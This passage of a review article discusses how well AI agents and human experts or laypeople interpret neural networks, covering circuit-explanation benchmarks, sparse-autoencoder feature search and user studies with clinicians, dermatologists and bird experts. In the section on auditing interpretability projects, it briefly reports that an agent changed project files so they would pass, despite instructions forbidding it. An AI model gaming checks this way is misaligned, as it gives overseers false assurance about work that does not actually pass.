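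Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with scrambled versions of them. Its accuracy hardly fell until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, and then it fell sharply. The sharp fall shows that the agent was using the experimental results. Its steady accuracy before that could mean either that it remembered the answers or that it found the pattern despite the noise.

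Comparing final answers also ignores how an agent reached them. A lucky guess and a well-tested conclusion get the same mark, which may be why the system that couldn't run experiments looked as good as the one that could.

### Agents tested on known mechanisms

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 small networks built to carry out known programs, such as calculating what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Because the researchers knew the programs, they knew what each of the 163 parts did without relying on expert opinion. The agent was also unlikely to have read about these circuits. It had to give each part one of five labels, describe the part's role in words and say what the whole network did. The researchers also tested three of the four models on a circuit with 10 parts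 in Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, for which they had found reference answers by experiment.

| Model running the agent | Labels correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Tasks correct | Code that ran without error | Llama parts described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
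| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | not tested |

The agents were right more often than the 44% they would have scored by always giving the most common label, so they had learned something about the parts. Their written descriptions were much weaker. Success on small artificial networks also may not carry over to ordinary ones, since on Llama, Gemini mistook parts whose activity only correlated with the right answer for causes of that answer.

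The agents were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. For a sample of 17 parts, human raters scored how well each hypothesis followed from what the agent had observed, on a scale from 0 to 2. The GPT, Claude and Gemini agents averaged 1.94. Their plans for testing the hypotheses scored between 1.24 and 1.71. In one case, the agent guessed that a part detected spam by combining information from earlier words, but it did not plan to test whether the part combined anything. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but almost half of its code failed to run.

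Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 31 of the networks without requiring it to follow their steps. It identified the task about 77% of the time, as often as their own agent did, so a grader who saw only the task descriptions would not have noticed that it worked differently. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, just observed it in 12, and in the other 4 worked out the task from examples without loading the network.

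*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sparse autoencoders. Each agent was given a concept, such as Portuguese text or cats, and had to find the feature that best matched it among 131,072 in a Google language model. The agent could write its own test passages and see which features were active on them. The researchers scored each choice on how strongly the feature responded to the concept compared with other features, how well it distinguished the concept from similar material, and how strongly amplifying it pushed the model to write about the concept.

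The best agent, which used Kimi K3, scored 65.82 overall, while features chosen by experts scored 85.56. The gap was small for distinguishing the concept from similar material, where the best agent scored 92.91 and the experts' features 98.92. It was much larger for changing what the model wrote, where the best agent, which used Grok 4.6, scored 31.47 and the experts' features 57.75. Some of the experts' features came from a public collection chosen for this purpose, and the researchers set the strength of amplification differently for them, so the gap doesn't show how a human expert would have done with the same tools and instructions. Newer models may also do better than those in these studies.

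The agents sometimes designed good tests but misread the results. Claude Opus 5 read one such test correctly. It found a feature that was active on sentences about cats, then tried phrases such as "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The feature was active on these too, so the agent concluded that it responded to the letters "cat" and rejected it. But the same model chose a feature for Portuguese that was more active on its own English test sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature that responds to descriptions of medical symptoms, chose one that was strongly active on a patient history with no symptoms, and wrongly dismissed that activation as negligible.

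### What is left for an expert

In all of these studies, people chose the question. Haklay, Khan and their colleagues told the agents which circuit to explain, and Tan and colleagues told them which concept to look for. None of the results shows whether an agent could decide which circuit or concept was worth studying.

Someone also has to choose what to compare a score with in order to interpret it. Heap and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones, which often scored about as well. They would not have got the idea from the trained networks' high scores alone. Once an expert has thought of this control, a program can run it every time. Expertise still matters, but the person who designs the procedure needs it more than the people who use it.

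Agents can sometimes think of an alternative explanation too, as Claude did with "copycat". *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well human experts and an agent found flaws in 30 interpretability projects, 20 of which agents had produced. The agent, which could read and run the code, found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found and 51 that they missed. Many of the extra problems were missing files, code that didn't run or results that came out differently the second time. In one project, an agent had written that its results "strongly" supported a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

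The experts found 20 problems that the agent missed, mostly about interpretation and scope. In one, a figure reported as an average over several tasks came from a single task. Bai and colleagues suggest that agents should check whether code runs and results repeat, while people judge a project's novelty, contribution and framing. Their comparison somewhat favours the agent, because it had three attempts at each project and a problem counted if it appeared in any of them. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one looked at each project. They spent 2.2 hours on a project on average, while the agent usually took under an hour. The agent also needed supervision, because in early runs it sometimes changed a project's files so that the project would pass, although its instructions forbade this.

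This division of labour may make it harder for people to become experts. In Nanda's account, running and debugging experiments gives the fastest feedback. If agents do that work, people will be left with the judgements that are hardest to learn from experience.

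## Specialists and laypeople tested on the same explanations

If experience makes people better at reading model internals, specialists should do better than laypeople when both look at the same explanation. Borowski and colleagues believed that their study was the first to compare the two groups, and they expected to find a difference.

### Choosing between two photographs

They ran two laboratory experiments with the two-photograph task, using units from InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors. The reference images were either natural (other photographs that excite the unit) or synthetic (feature visualizations). All 10 participants in Experiment I were experts. They chose the right photograph 92% of the time with natural references, 82% with synthetic ones and close to 50% with none, so the two photographs alone were little help in choosing.

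Experiment II compared 10 experts with 13 laypeople on the same images. Each person did 160 main trials, 20 for each combination of image type and layout. The four layouts showed one or nine exciting images, with or without the same number of unexciting ones. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = .44). If background made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in 44% of such experiments. Image type had a large effect on both groups. In the layout with nine exciting and nine unexciting images, participants scored 91% with natural images and 72% with synthetic ones.

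The experts in Experiment II did not do significantly better than the laypeople in the same experiment. With synthetic images in the same layout, the experts in Experiment I scored 82% and the mixed group in Experiment II scored 72%. This difference does not show that expertise helped, because the two experiments used different sets of units.

Borowski and colleagues also divided the experts into those who had only worked with image networks, those who had read about feature visualization, and those who had used it. On synthetic images, scores fell with expertise in Experiment I and rose with it in Experiment II. Some of these subgroups had a single member, so neither trend is strong evidence. Computational neuroscientists, many of whom are familiar with similar images from animal research, did about as well as specialists in computer vision and machine learning.

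The researchers concluded that people don't need extensive experience with such networks to do well on this task, and that later studies might use laypeople instead of experts. The laypeople's scores support the first conclusion, but 23 people are too few to show whether experience gives any advantage.

### What groups of 10 and 13 can reveal

The power of a study is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To calculate it, suppose that experts really are better than laypeople by d standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much scores vary within a group. The gap that researchers observe will be larger or smaller than d by luck. The typical size of that error, also in standard deviations, depends only on the size of the groups:

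standard error = √(1/10 + 1/13) ≈ 0.42

For a result to count as significant by the usual standard, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.42 ≈ 1.2

A gap of 1.2 standard deviations is very large, because it would put the average expert ahead of about 88% of laypeople. If the true gap were half a standard deviation, the average expert would still be ahead of 69% of laypeople, but an experiment of this size would miss the gap about four times in five. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 64 people in each group.

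For two groups, the test statistic F is the observed gap divided by its standard error, then squared. The published F was 0.6 and the standard error was 0.42 standard deviations, so the observed gap was √0.6 × 0.42, or about 0.33 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 standard deviations in the opposite direction to 1.2 in the observed one, so the experiment is consistent with both no difference and a large one.

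In the fullest layout, the published error bars imply a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points with natural images and 10 with synthetic ones, so a gap of 1.2 standard deviations would be roughly 9 or 11 points, respectively. Overall scores rest on eight times as many trials and probably varied less, so the detectable gap in them was probably smaller. Much of the variation within one layout may have been luck, because a person whose true accuracy is 72% will get scores that vary by about 10 points from one set of 20 trials to the next.

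The experiment measured the effect of image type much more precisely than the effect of expertise, because every participant saw both types of image and so served as their own comparison. The p-values alone, .44 for expertise and below .001 for image type, therefore don't show that image type matters more. But the effect sizes do suggest it. Natural images added 19 points in the fullest layout, more than the largest expert advantage that is plausible given the data. This is good evidence that improving the explanation helps more than having an expert read it, at least on this task.

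### Why experts had little room to do better

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that good and very good participants score nearly the same. With nine exciting and nine unexciting natural images, participants averaged 91%, which left experts at most nine points to gain. Scores were high partly because Borowski and colleagues took one photograph from the top and one from the bottom of a ranking of 50,000, to learn how useful the images could be at best. A few participants said they could sometimes recognize the unexciting photograph and choose the other one by elimination.

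The ceiling effect probably doesn't explain the whole result. Participants averaged only 64% with a single synthetic image, so experts had room to do much better. If the ceiling had hidden an expert advantage on natural images, experts should have outperformed laypeople on synthetic ones. A test for that pattern found no significant effect (p = .53), but it was limited by the same small sample of 23 participants.

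The instructions also made technical knowledge less useful. The first author explained the task to each participant in person and told laypeople that a "computer program" had "favorite images", so they did not need to know what an activation was. This was a sensible way to keep jargon from disadvantaging them. However, participants were not told which layer a unit came from. Early layers tend to detect stripes, colours and textures, while later ones tend to detect parts of objects, so a specialist who knew the layer would know what kind of similarity to look for.

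Finally, the feedback after each trial may have narrowed any gap. Laypeople in particular said it helped them learn new strategies, though the researchers didn't ask the experts in Experiment II about this. If the experts started ahead and the laypeople caught up, the average over 160 trials would hide most of the difference. Comparing the groups on their first 20 trials would test this, but the results would be even noisier.

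### Predicting the effect of a grey square

Zimmermann and colleagues, including Borowski, then made the task harder. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit and covered part of each with a plain square, its sides 40% as long as the photograph's. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that would excite the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, the right choice is the copy in which the head is still visible.

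The researchers recruited 323 crowdworkers and analysed the answers of 50 people in each of five conditions. Those who saw reference images had to get a whole block of practice trials right, with feedback, before starting the 18 main trials, which had no feedback. For comparison, the researchers also calculated how well someone would do by following a simple rule without looking at any reference images.

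| What the person saw, or the rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for one patch | 66–67% |
| Rule: choose the copy that shows more of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square hides the plainer area | 63% |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. All the explanations helped a little, and none helped more than the others. The best condition was only about four points better than a rule that needs no explanation.

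The two experts were Zimmermann and Borowski themselves. They scored one to six points higher than the crowdworkers, depending on the condition. They had designed the task and had already labelled the main object in each photograph, and they saw the same photographs again in every condition. Their small lead could have come from knowledge of networks, practice, memory or caring more about the result, and because both of them differed from the crowdworkers in all of these ways, the comparison can't show which one mattered.

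Their scores are more useful as an upper limit. The researchers included them to estimate the best a person could do and to check that the crowdworkers were making an effort. If people with every advantage got no more than about 73% right, the pictures probably don't contain enough information for anyone to do much better. In lens model terms, task predictability from these cues seems low, so training would have little to improve. Two people are a small sample for estimating a limit, but a large undetected expert advantage now seems less likely for this task than for the two-photograph one.

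Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the original two-photograph comparison with 260 crowdworkers, half of whom saw natural images and half synthetic ones. The crowdworkers scored 84% with natural images and 65% with synthetic ones, while the experts in the laboratory scored 92% and 82%. These gaps can't be attributed to expertise, because the two groups were tested differently. The crowdworkers did nine main trials at home, while the laboratory participants did 45 with each type of image and got feedback on every one. The crowdworkers also judged only one of the four kinds of unit that the experts had seen.

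For this repeat, the researchers calculated in advance how many people they needed to detect an effect of image type half as large as the original one, but they made no such calculation for expertise. They cited the absence of a significant difference between experts and laypeople as a further reason for using crowdworkers, although that comparison involved groups of only 10 and 13 people. The repeat tested hundreds of people, but only the two experts who designed it could represent specialists.

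### Deciding whether the model is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested a different use of explanations. Participants saw a photograph, an image network's label for it and the network's confidence in that label, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map made with a popular method called GradCAM. Others saw the three most similar training photographs from the category the network had chosen. If the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, for instance, they saw three lorikeets and could notice that the colours didn't match.

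*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) distinguishes tasks like this from forward simulation, in which researchers hide the model's answer. Participants here could see the answer, so they could judge it from their own knowledge of birds without using the explanation.

The main study had 320 lay participants, of whom 161 judged everyday categories and 159 judged dog breeds. At least 30 laypeople worked with each type of explanation. The researchers then gave the everyday version to 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, choosing people who knew the relevant type of explanation well.

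| Explanation | Laypeople | Machine-learning experts |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.4% | not tested |
| Heat map | 72.6% | 68.0% (5 people) |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 76.7% (6 people) |

Experts did no better than laypeople with the photographs and scored 4.6 points lower with the heat maps. That difference could easily be chance, because there were only five experts and their scores varied widely, which gives their average a standard error of about four points. Each expert judged only 30 images, and luck alone would make a score on 30 questions vary by about eight points.

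Nguyen and colleagues describe the photographs as significantly more useful to experts than the heat maps. This is plausible, because the experts' averages differ in the same direction as the laypeople's. But a standard test on the published figures gives a p-value of about .09, so the expert results alone are weak evidence of a difference, even though the experts' averages are nearly nine points apart.

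Two details of the design make the numbers harder to interpret. The network was wrong on about two thirds of the images, because the researchers included ordinary mistakes and images altered to fool it, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, almost the same as the experts with heat maps. The researchers also excluded any layperson who missed even one of ten easy check questions in the everyday version. The experts averaged 9.8 out of 10 on these, so at least one in each expert group had missed a question that would have disqualified a layperson. The study therefore compared unscreened experts with the more careful part of the lay sample.

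Knowledge of machine learning may be the wrong kind of expertise for this task. A bird-watcher can tell a lorikeet from a bee-eater without knowing what GradCAM is. Lay participants who said they already knew a category were between 1 and 6 points more accurate on it. On dog breeds, which most of them didn't know well, they scored between 57% and 62%, and they did no better with heat maps or similar photographs than with the confidence score alone. The study included no group of dog experts. Clinicians who judge medical models are a closer example of people with that kind of subject knowledge.

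### Finding the sentence that mattered

Levy and colleagues tested people on reasoning text instead of images. One question from their deleted-sentence task shows how predicting the effect of a deletion differs from ordinary reading. The problem says that James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and asks how far he runs in a week. The model's reasoning text includes these four marked sentences:

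- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: an announcement that it will begin with the components of the problem

Later the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is C, because when the researchers deleted it, the model instead began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Participants also saw these words as a hint. Most readers would probably pick B because it contains the number 60, but the problem also contains that number, and the model can still read the problem after the researchers delete B.

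The 80 participants averaged 29%, with scores ranging from 12% to 48%. They averaged about 52 seconds per question, and taking longer didn't help. The 37 people with a STEM background scored 28%, while 31 people without one scored 30%. The 68 who said they were familiar with reasoning text scored 29%, and the other 12 scored 30%.

These comparisons are more sensitive than those in the image studies. The same calculation as before gives the smallest true gap that each one would detect 80% of the time:

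| Comparison | Sizes of the groups | Detectable gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues: experts and laypeople | 10 and 13 | 1.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues: experts and laypeople with heat maps | 5 and about 30 | 1.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues: experts and laypeople with similar photographs | 6 and about 30 | 1.3 |
| Levy and colleagues: technical and other backgrounds | 37 and 31 | 0.7 |
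| Levy and colleagues: familiar and unfamiliar with reasoning text | 68 and 12 | 0.9 |

In Levy and colleagues' study, a gap of 0.7 standard deviations was about six percentage points, so a technical degree is unlikely to help much on these questions. But the study didn't sample interpretability specialists as a group. Most participants were familiar with reasoning text, which is very different from having run deletion experiments. Someone who had run them would know that a model can reread the problem at every step. That fact might be enough to rule out B in the question about James, and a researcher could tell it to a beginner in one sentence.

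Levy and colleagues call the failure universal, which is fair in that nobody did well, but the scores suggest modest real differences between participants. If everyone had guessed, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points, but it was 8.6. The best score, 48%, would also be unusual among 80 guessers. None of the recorded backgrounds explains these differences.

Scores also varied with the model that had written the text. Participants got 37.8% of the questions about DeepSeek-R1 right, but only 20.9% of those about Qwen3, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. People who do worse than chance must be using a cue that points to the wrong answer. The gap could come from a difference between the models or from the particular questions. There were only about 25 questions for each model, and the published analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between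 questions.

### Does deleting one sentence measure influence?

Levy and colleagues define influence by deletion. If q is the problem and s₁, s₂ and so on are the sentences of the reasoning text, an earlier sentence influences a later one, sₜ, when

M(q, all sentences before sₜ) ≠ M(q, the same sentences without the earlier one)

Here M stands for the next sentence the model writes, and ≠ means the two results differ in meaning. A second language model rated the similarity of each pair, and the researchers kept only clear cases. They also made the first model always choose its most probable next word, so random variation couldn't produce a difference.

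This definition misses influence when the same information appears more than once. If the problem and sentence B both give the length of a sprint, the model may be using both, but deleting either one might change nothing. The same problem arose in the tiny network with two redundant units, where each unit seemed irrelevant when a reader switched it off. A participant who chose B was wrong about the effect of deleting it, but may have been right that the model used it.

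The definition can also count influence that matters little to the solution. In another question, a model works out the price of 16 glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?" At least half of the participants thought this sentence depended on an earlier calculation of the discounted price. The right answer was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model would have stated the total cost instead. Perhaps the casual opening makes the model more likely to express doubt later, but that explanation is easy to invent after seeing the answer. The test looks only at the next sentence, so it doesn't show whether the model would have checked its work a sentence later.

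The test was fair despite these objections, because the instructions told participants exactly what the researchers had deleted and what to predict. Most people still predicted it badly. The majority was right when the effect of a deletion followed the logic of the text, as when "Let me calculate 25% of 16" led to dividing 16 by 4. The results are good evidence that people can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence just by reading, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reaches its answer, since deletion captures only part of that process.

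The study's abstract gives 42% as the share of questions on which the most popular answer was right, among those where participants largely agreed, but the main text gives 40%. The 40% figure is safer because there were 25 such questions, and 42% of 25 is ten and a half. The 42% could be 21 out of all 50 questions, but the main text gives 40% for that set too. The difference matters little in practice, since 25 random guesses would include 10 or more correct ones about 7% of the time.

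### Later studies of language models

More recent studies of language models have mostly tested one kind of participant at a time. The user study in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), aimed at practitioners in interpretability, AI safety and model development, compared two formats for describing a model's features. Its results can suggest which format suits those practitioners, but not whether other people would understand the descriptions equally well.

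In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed participants a yes-or-no question with a "robot's" answer and asked them to predict the robot's answer to an altered version of the question. Participants predicted more accurately when they could also read the robot's explanation. This suggests that reasoning text can help people predict an answer even if, as in Levy and colleagues' study, they can't tell which sentence mattered.

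Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges. Explanations helped the weaker judge about twice as much as the stronger one, which already predicted the answers fairly well without them. If people are similar, a good explanation could narrow the gap between specialists and laypeople, and testing them only with the explanation would not reveal the specialists' original lead. Testing both groups with and without explanations would show whether this happens, but the evidence so far comes only from language models.

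In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) gave 149 people 20 minutes to review comments that a language model had classified as toxic or not, with the ten most influential words highlighted. Participants then answered 12 questions about the system, worth up to 15 points. Previous experience with AI had no detectable relation to their scores (p = .572). Scores were slightly lower among older people, by about two thirds of a point for every ten years of age, and also among people who were more open to new experiences.

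However, the participants had little experience to compare. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their experience at 3.15 on average, and nobody gave a rating above 6. Some questions were also about how to use the interface, not how the model reached its decisions. Nimmo and colleagues suggest that lay users may be more alike than different, which fits the data. The results don't show how someone with a self-rating of 9 would do.

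### Tasks that need technical knowledge

Most of these tests cover only the last step of an investigation. Someone else has already chosen the unit, found images that activate it and decided which comparison would be informative. Participants only have to notice what several pictures have in common, which nearly everyone has practised since childhood. The results suggest that specialists have no enormous advantage at this step, and researchers can safely use laypeople if they only want to compare explanations. But the tests don't show whether specialists would be better at choosing the unit or the images.

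In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) had laypeople do more of the work themselves. They taught 13 philosophy graduate students to use the logit lens, a method that translates a language model's intermediate state at each layer into the words it comes closest to. To find out whether gender stereotypes appear inside a model, one student wrote a prompt that paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", and ended with "pilot". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot".

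Nine of the ten students who completed the workshop found something potentially interesting in this way. But the student who wrote the prompt about pilots didn't know how to get from one example to a firm conclusion about the model. Others could also ask a question and write a single prompt, but struggled to design an experiment that would test a general claim. Some of the difficulty came from the programming that the workshop required. The rest came from deciding which prompts to compare and how many, where an experienced researcher would probably do better. The workshop had no group of specialists for comparison.

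Lincroft and colleagues then built a tool that needs no programming. Users copy part of the model's state from one prompt into another with the mouse and see whether the output changes. The researchers compared it with an existing teaching tool in a study of 61 non-experts. Of the 32 who used the new tool, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used the other. The test of what participants had learned was inconclusive, and the researchers claim neither that one tool was better nor that the two were equal. Borowski and colleagues' result likewise shows neither that experts or laypeople were better nor that the two groups were equal.

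A more informative comparison would give specialists and laypeople the same unexplained features and a tool like this one. Each person would choose and run a fixed number of tests, then predict what the features do on new text. With 200 laypeople, the study would need only about 37 specialists to detect a gap of half a standard deviation between the groups 80% of the time.

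## Subject experts faced with faulty models

Knowledge of neural networks gave no clear advantage in those comparisons, including the one in which machine-learning researchers judged image labels. Knowledge of the subject may help more. Someone who knows medicine can catch a faulty medical model in two ways, which are easy to confuse because in both the person rejects the model's answer.

Suppose a model reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray. A radiologist can check the answer by looking at the X-ray and, if the lungs are clear, conclude that the model is wrong. This check requires only the model's diagnosis, not an explanation. The radiologist can also check the model's reasons by looking at a heat map. If it highlights a printed label in the corner of the image, the radiologist can conclude that the model relies on something unrelated to the lungs.

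Doctors can evaluate a model only by checking its reasons, because checking an answer evaluates just that answer and works worst on the difficult cases where a doctor most wants help. A radiologist who notices that the model relies on the label can expect it to fail in any hospital that prints its labels differently, even if the model diagnosed that patient correctly. To use an explanation this way, the radiologist has to look at it, recognize that the highlighted part is irrelevant, infer that the model depends on that part, and then give the model's answers less weight. Medical training helps mainly with recognizing what is irrelevant.

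Checking what a model bases its decisions on sometimes takes only subject knowledge that everyone has. The person who flagged gender-related features in Marks and colleagues' classifier just had to know that gender doesn't make someone a professor or a nurse.

### Clinicians and a biased model

A randomized trial with 457 clinicians tested whether explanations help subject experts resist a faulty model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure. They saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

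The clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then diagnosed six patients using a model's predictions, which came from a standard model for three patients and a systematically biased one for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
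|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

All the clinicians could check the biased model's answers against the X-rays and laboratory results, but only those with heat maps could check its reasons. The difference between clinicians with and without heat maps, 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), therefore measures how much the heat maps helped. They may have helped a little or not at all. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have offset less than two thirds of the harm the biased model did.

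The heat maps did contain a warning, because for the biased model they highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as bone density. The clinicians presumably knew that low bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, so a lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers pointed instead to clinicians' limited knowledge of AI. Someone who doesn't know that a model can learn to rely on an irrelevant feature may dismiss a coloured patch over a bone as a quirk of the display. They also have to work out from the patch that the model relied on the bone's density. This looks like fractionated expertise, since someone can be good at reading X-rays without being good at judging a model that reads them.

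The trial didn't test this explanation, because it had no group of clinicians with training in AI. It also had no lay group, so it doesn't show that medical knowledge is useless for checking a model's reasons. Laypeople might have ignored the heat maps completely, or trusted the biased model more because of them.

Heat maps also did little to help neurosurgeons. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the research, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, with a model's prediction, and with both a prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the heat map was added, but the second increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The study it considered most rigorous compared three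 types of explanation among 118 participants, none of whom were experts. Neither that study nor the one of neurosurgeons compared experts with laypeople.

### Dermatologists who could adjust the model's reasons

Heat maps may be a poor way to explain a model's diagnosis to a doctor. A concept bottleneck model explains its diagnosis in words that doctors already use. It first estimates whether each sign on a list, such as "plaque" or "scale" on the skin, is present, and then makes its diagnosis from those estimates.

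*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested such a model with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. Each participant classified ten photographs as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's diagnosis and its estimates for 22 signs, and could move a slider to change any estimate and see whether the diagnosis changed. The model was right on 88% of its test images but on only 70% of the images in the study.

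The dermatologists were right 78% of the time. The published figures for accuracy and agreement imply that they correctly classified about nine in ten of the photographs that the model got right, but only about half of those it got wrong, which is about as many as they would have got right by guessing. The model may have misled them, or those photographs may have been hard for everyone. The study doesn't show which, because nobody classified the photographs without the model.

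Seven of the 12 used the sliders. When participants didn't use them, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 82% of the time, more often than the model was right. When they moved at least one, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that participants trusted the model too much when they didn't use the sliders, and that using them brought trust closer to the model's accuracy. But participants may have used the sliders mainly when they already disagreed with the model. Accuracy was almost the same for those who used the sliders (78.6%) and those who didn't (78.0%).

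The half of the participants who also saw heat maps scored 81.7%, compared with 75.0% for the rest. The difference is only four diagnoses out of 60 and could easily be due to chance (p = .09).

When participants used the sliders to correct the model's estimates of the signs, the estimates generally became more accurate, but the diagnoses did not improve. Only 14 of the 93 adjustments changed the diagnosis. The model apparently weighted the signs differently than a dermatologist would. Someone who only checked that the list of signs was medically sensible would have misunderstood how the model reached its diagnosis. Even dermatologists, who know which signs matter for the disease, have to experiment to find out which ones affect the model's diagnosis.

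The researchers also tested 104 people without specialist skills, who played blackjack with the help of a different model. Those who moved the sliders agreed with the model more often than those who didn't, the reverse of the pattern among the dermatologists. Furby and colleagues suspect that people without expertise follow a model when they are unsure. That is plausible, but the tasks differed too much for the comparison to show it.

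### People who already knew the answer

Checking the answer is easier to study, because researchers can ask people in advance whether they know it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked secondary-school graduates about difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. For each problem, participants first said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve it with more time, or couldn't solve it. They then judged an answer by the language model DeepSeek-R1. Each participant judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. Participants were split into five random groups of 25, which saw different explanations. The table gives the percentage of judgements that were right.

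| What participants saw | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it" | "I cannot solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Answer and reasoning text | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning text | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

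People who knew the answer did best with no explanation, as expected if they were comparing the model's answer with their own. People who didn't know it scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when they saw only the model's answer, and somewhat better with every type of explanation. If these patterns are real, explanations are most useful to people who can't check the model's answer themselves, and may distract people who can.

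The evidence for this is weak, however. Palod and colleagues don't report how many judgements each percentage in the table is based on, and some may be based on very few. For example, 8 and 10 right judgements out of 13 would give 61.5% and 76.9%. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and they probably knew the answers to the easier problems, so the results in the "I know the answer" column may reflect the difficulty of the problems as much as the participants' expertise.

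The paper's main claim, that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is right, also goes beyond its results. People who saw reasoning text accepted 75% of the right answers, compared with 60% among those who saw only the answer, but both groups accepted 54% of the wrong answers. The claim fits one-sided arguments slightly better, since people who saw them accepted 58% of the wrong answers. People who saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest, 47%, but with about 100 wrong answers per group, the seven-point difference from 54% could be chance.

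### When the explanation is wrong

A model can also give the right answer with a bad explanation. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* with 136 people, most of whom knew something about birds. They used a test to divide the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Participants named the species in each of 12 photographs, saw a model's answer and an explanation, and answered again. The model was right about six of the birds.

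The explanation was either a sentence describing the bird or the three training photographs that were most similar according to the model's features. Half of the explanations didn't fit the model's answer. In one example, the model recognized a Nashville warbler, but the three photographs showed three other species.

Among participants who saw photographs, non-experts were right 8% of the time without the model and 43% with it, while experts went from 46% to 55%. The model alone scored 50%, so only experts did better with it than it did by itself. Non-experts scored 49.3% when the photographs fitted the model's answer and 36.7% when they didn't. With sentences instead of photographs, the difference was smaller, 48.8% compared with 42.9%. The quality of the explanation had more effect on how often non-experts accepted the model's right answers than on how often experts did.

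Non-experts may still have reasoned sensibly. Three photographs of the wrong species are a good reason to doubt an answer, and a person who can name only one bird in twelve has little else to go on. But in the study, mismatched photographs accompanied right and wrong answers equally often, so anyone who relied on them would have rejected right answers as well as wrong ones. In ordinary use, a mismatch might well be a sign that the model's answer is unreliable.

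Experts had a different weakness. They sometimes gave up a correct answer because the model's wrong answer came with consistent evidence. When experts had named a bird correctly and then saw the model give a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't fit the model's answer, but only 29% of the time if all three photographs showed the species the model had named. Checking a model's answer therefore requires enough confidence in one's own answer to keep it, as well as knowledge of the subject.

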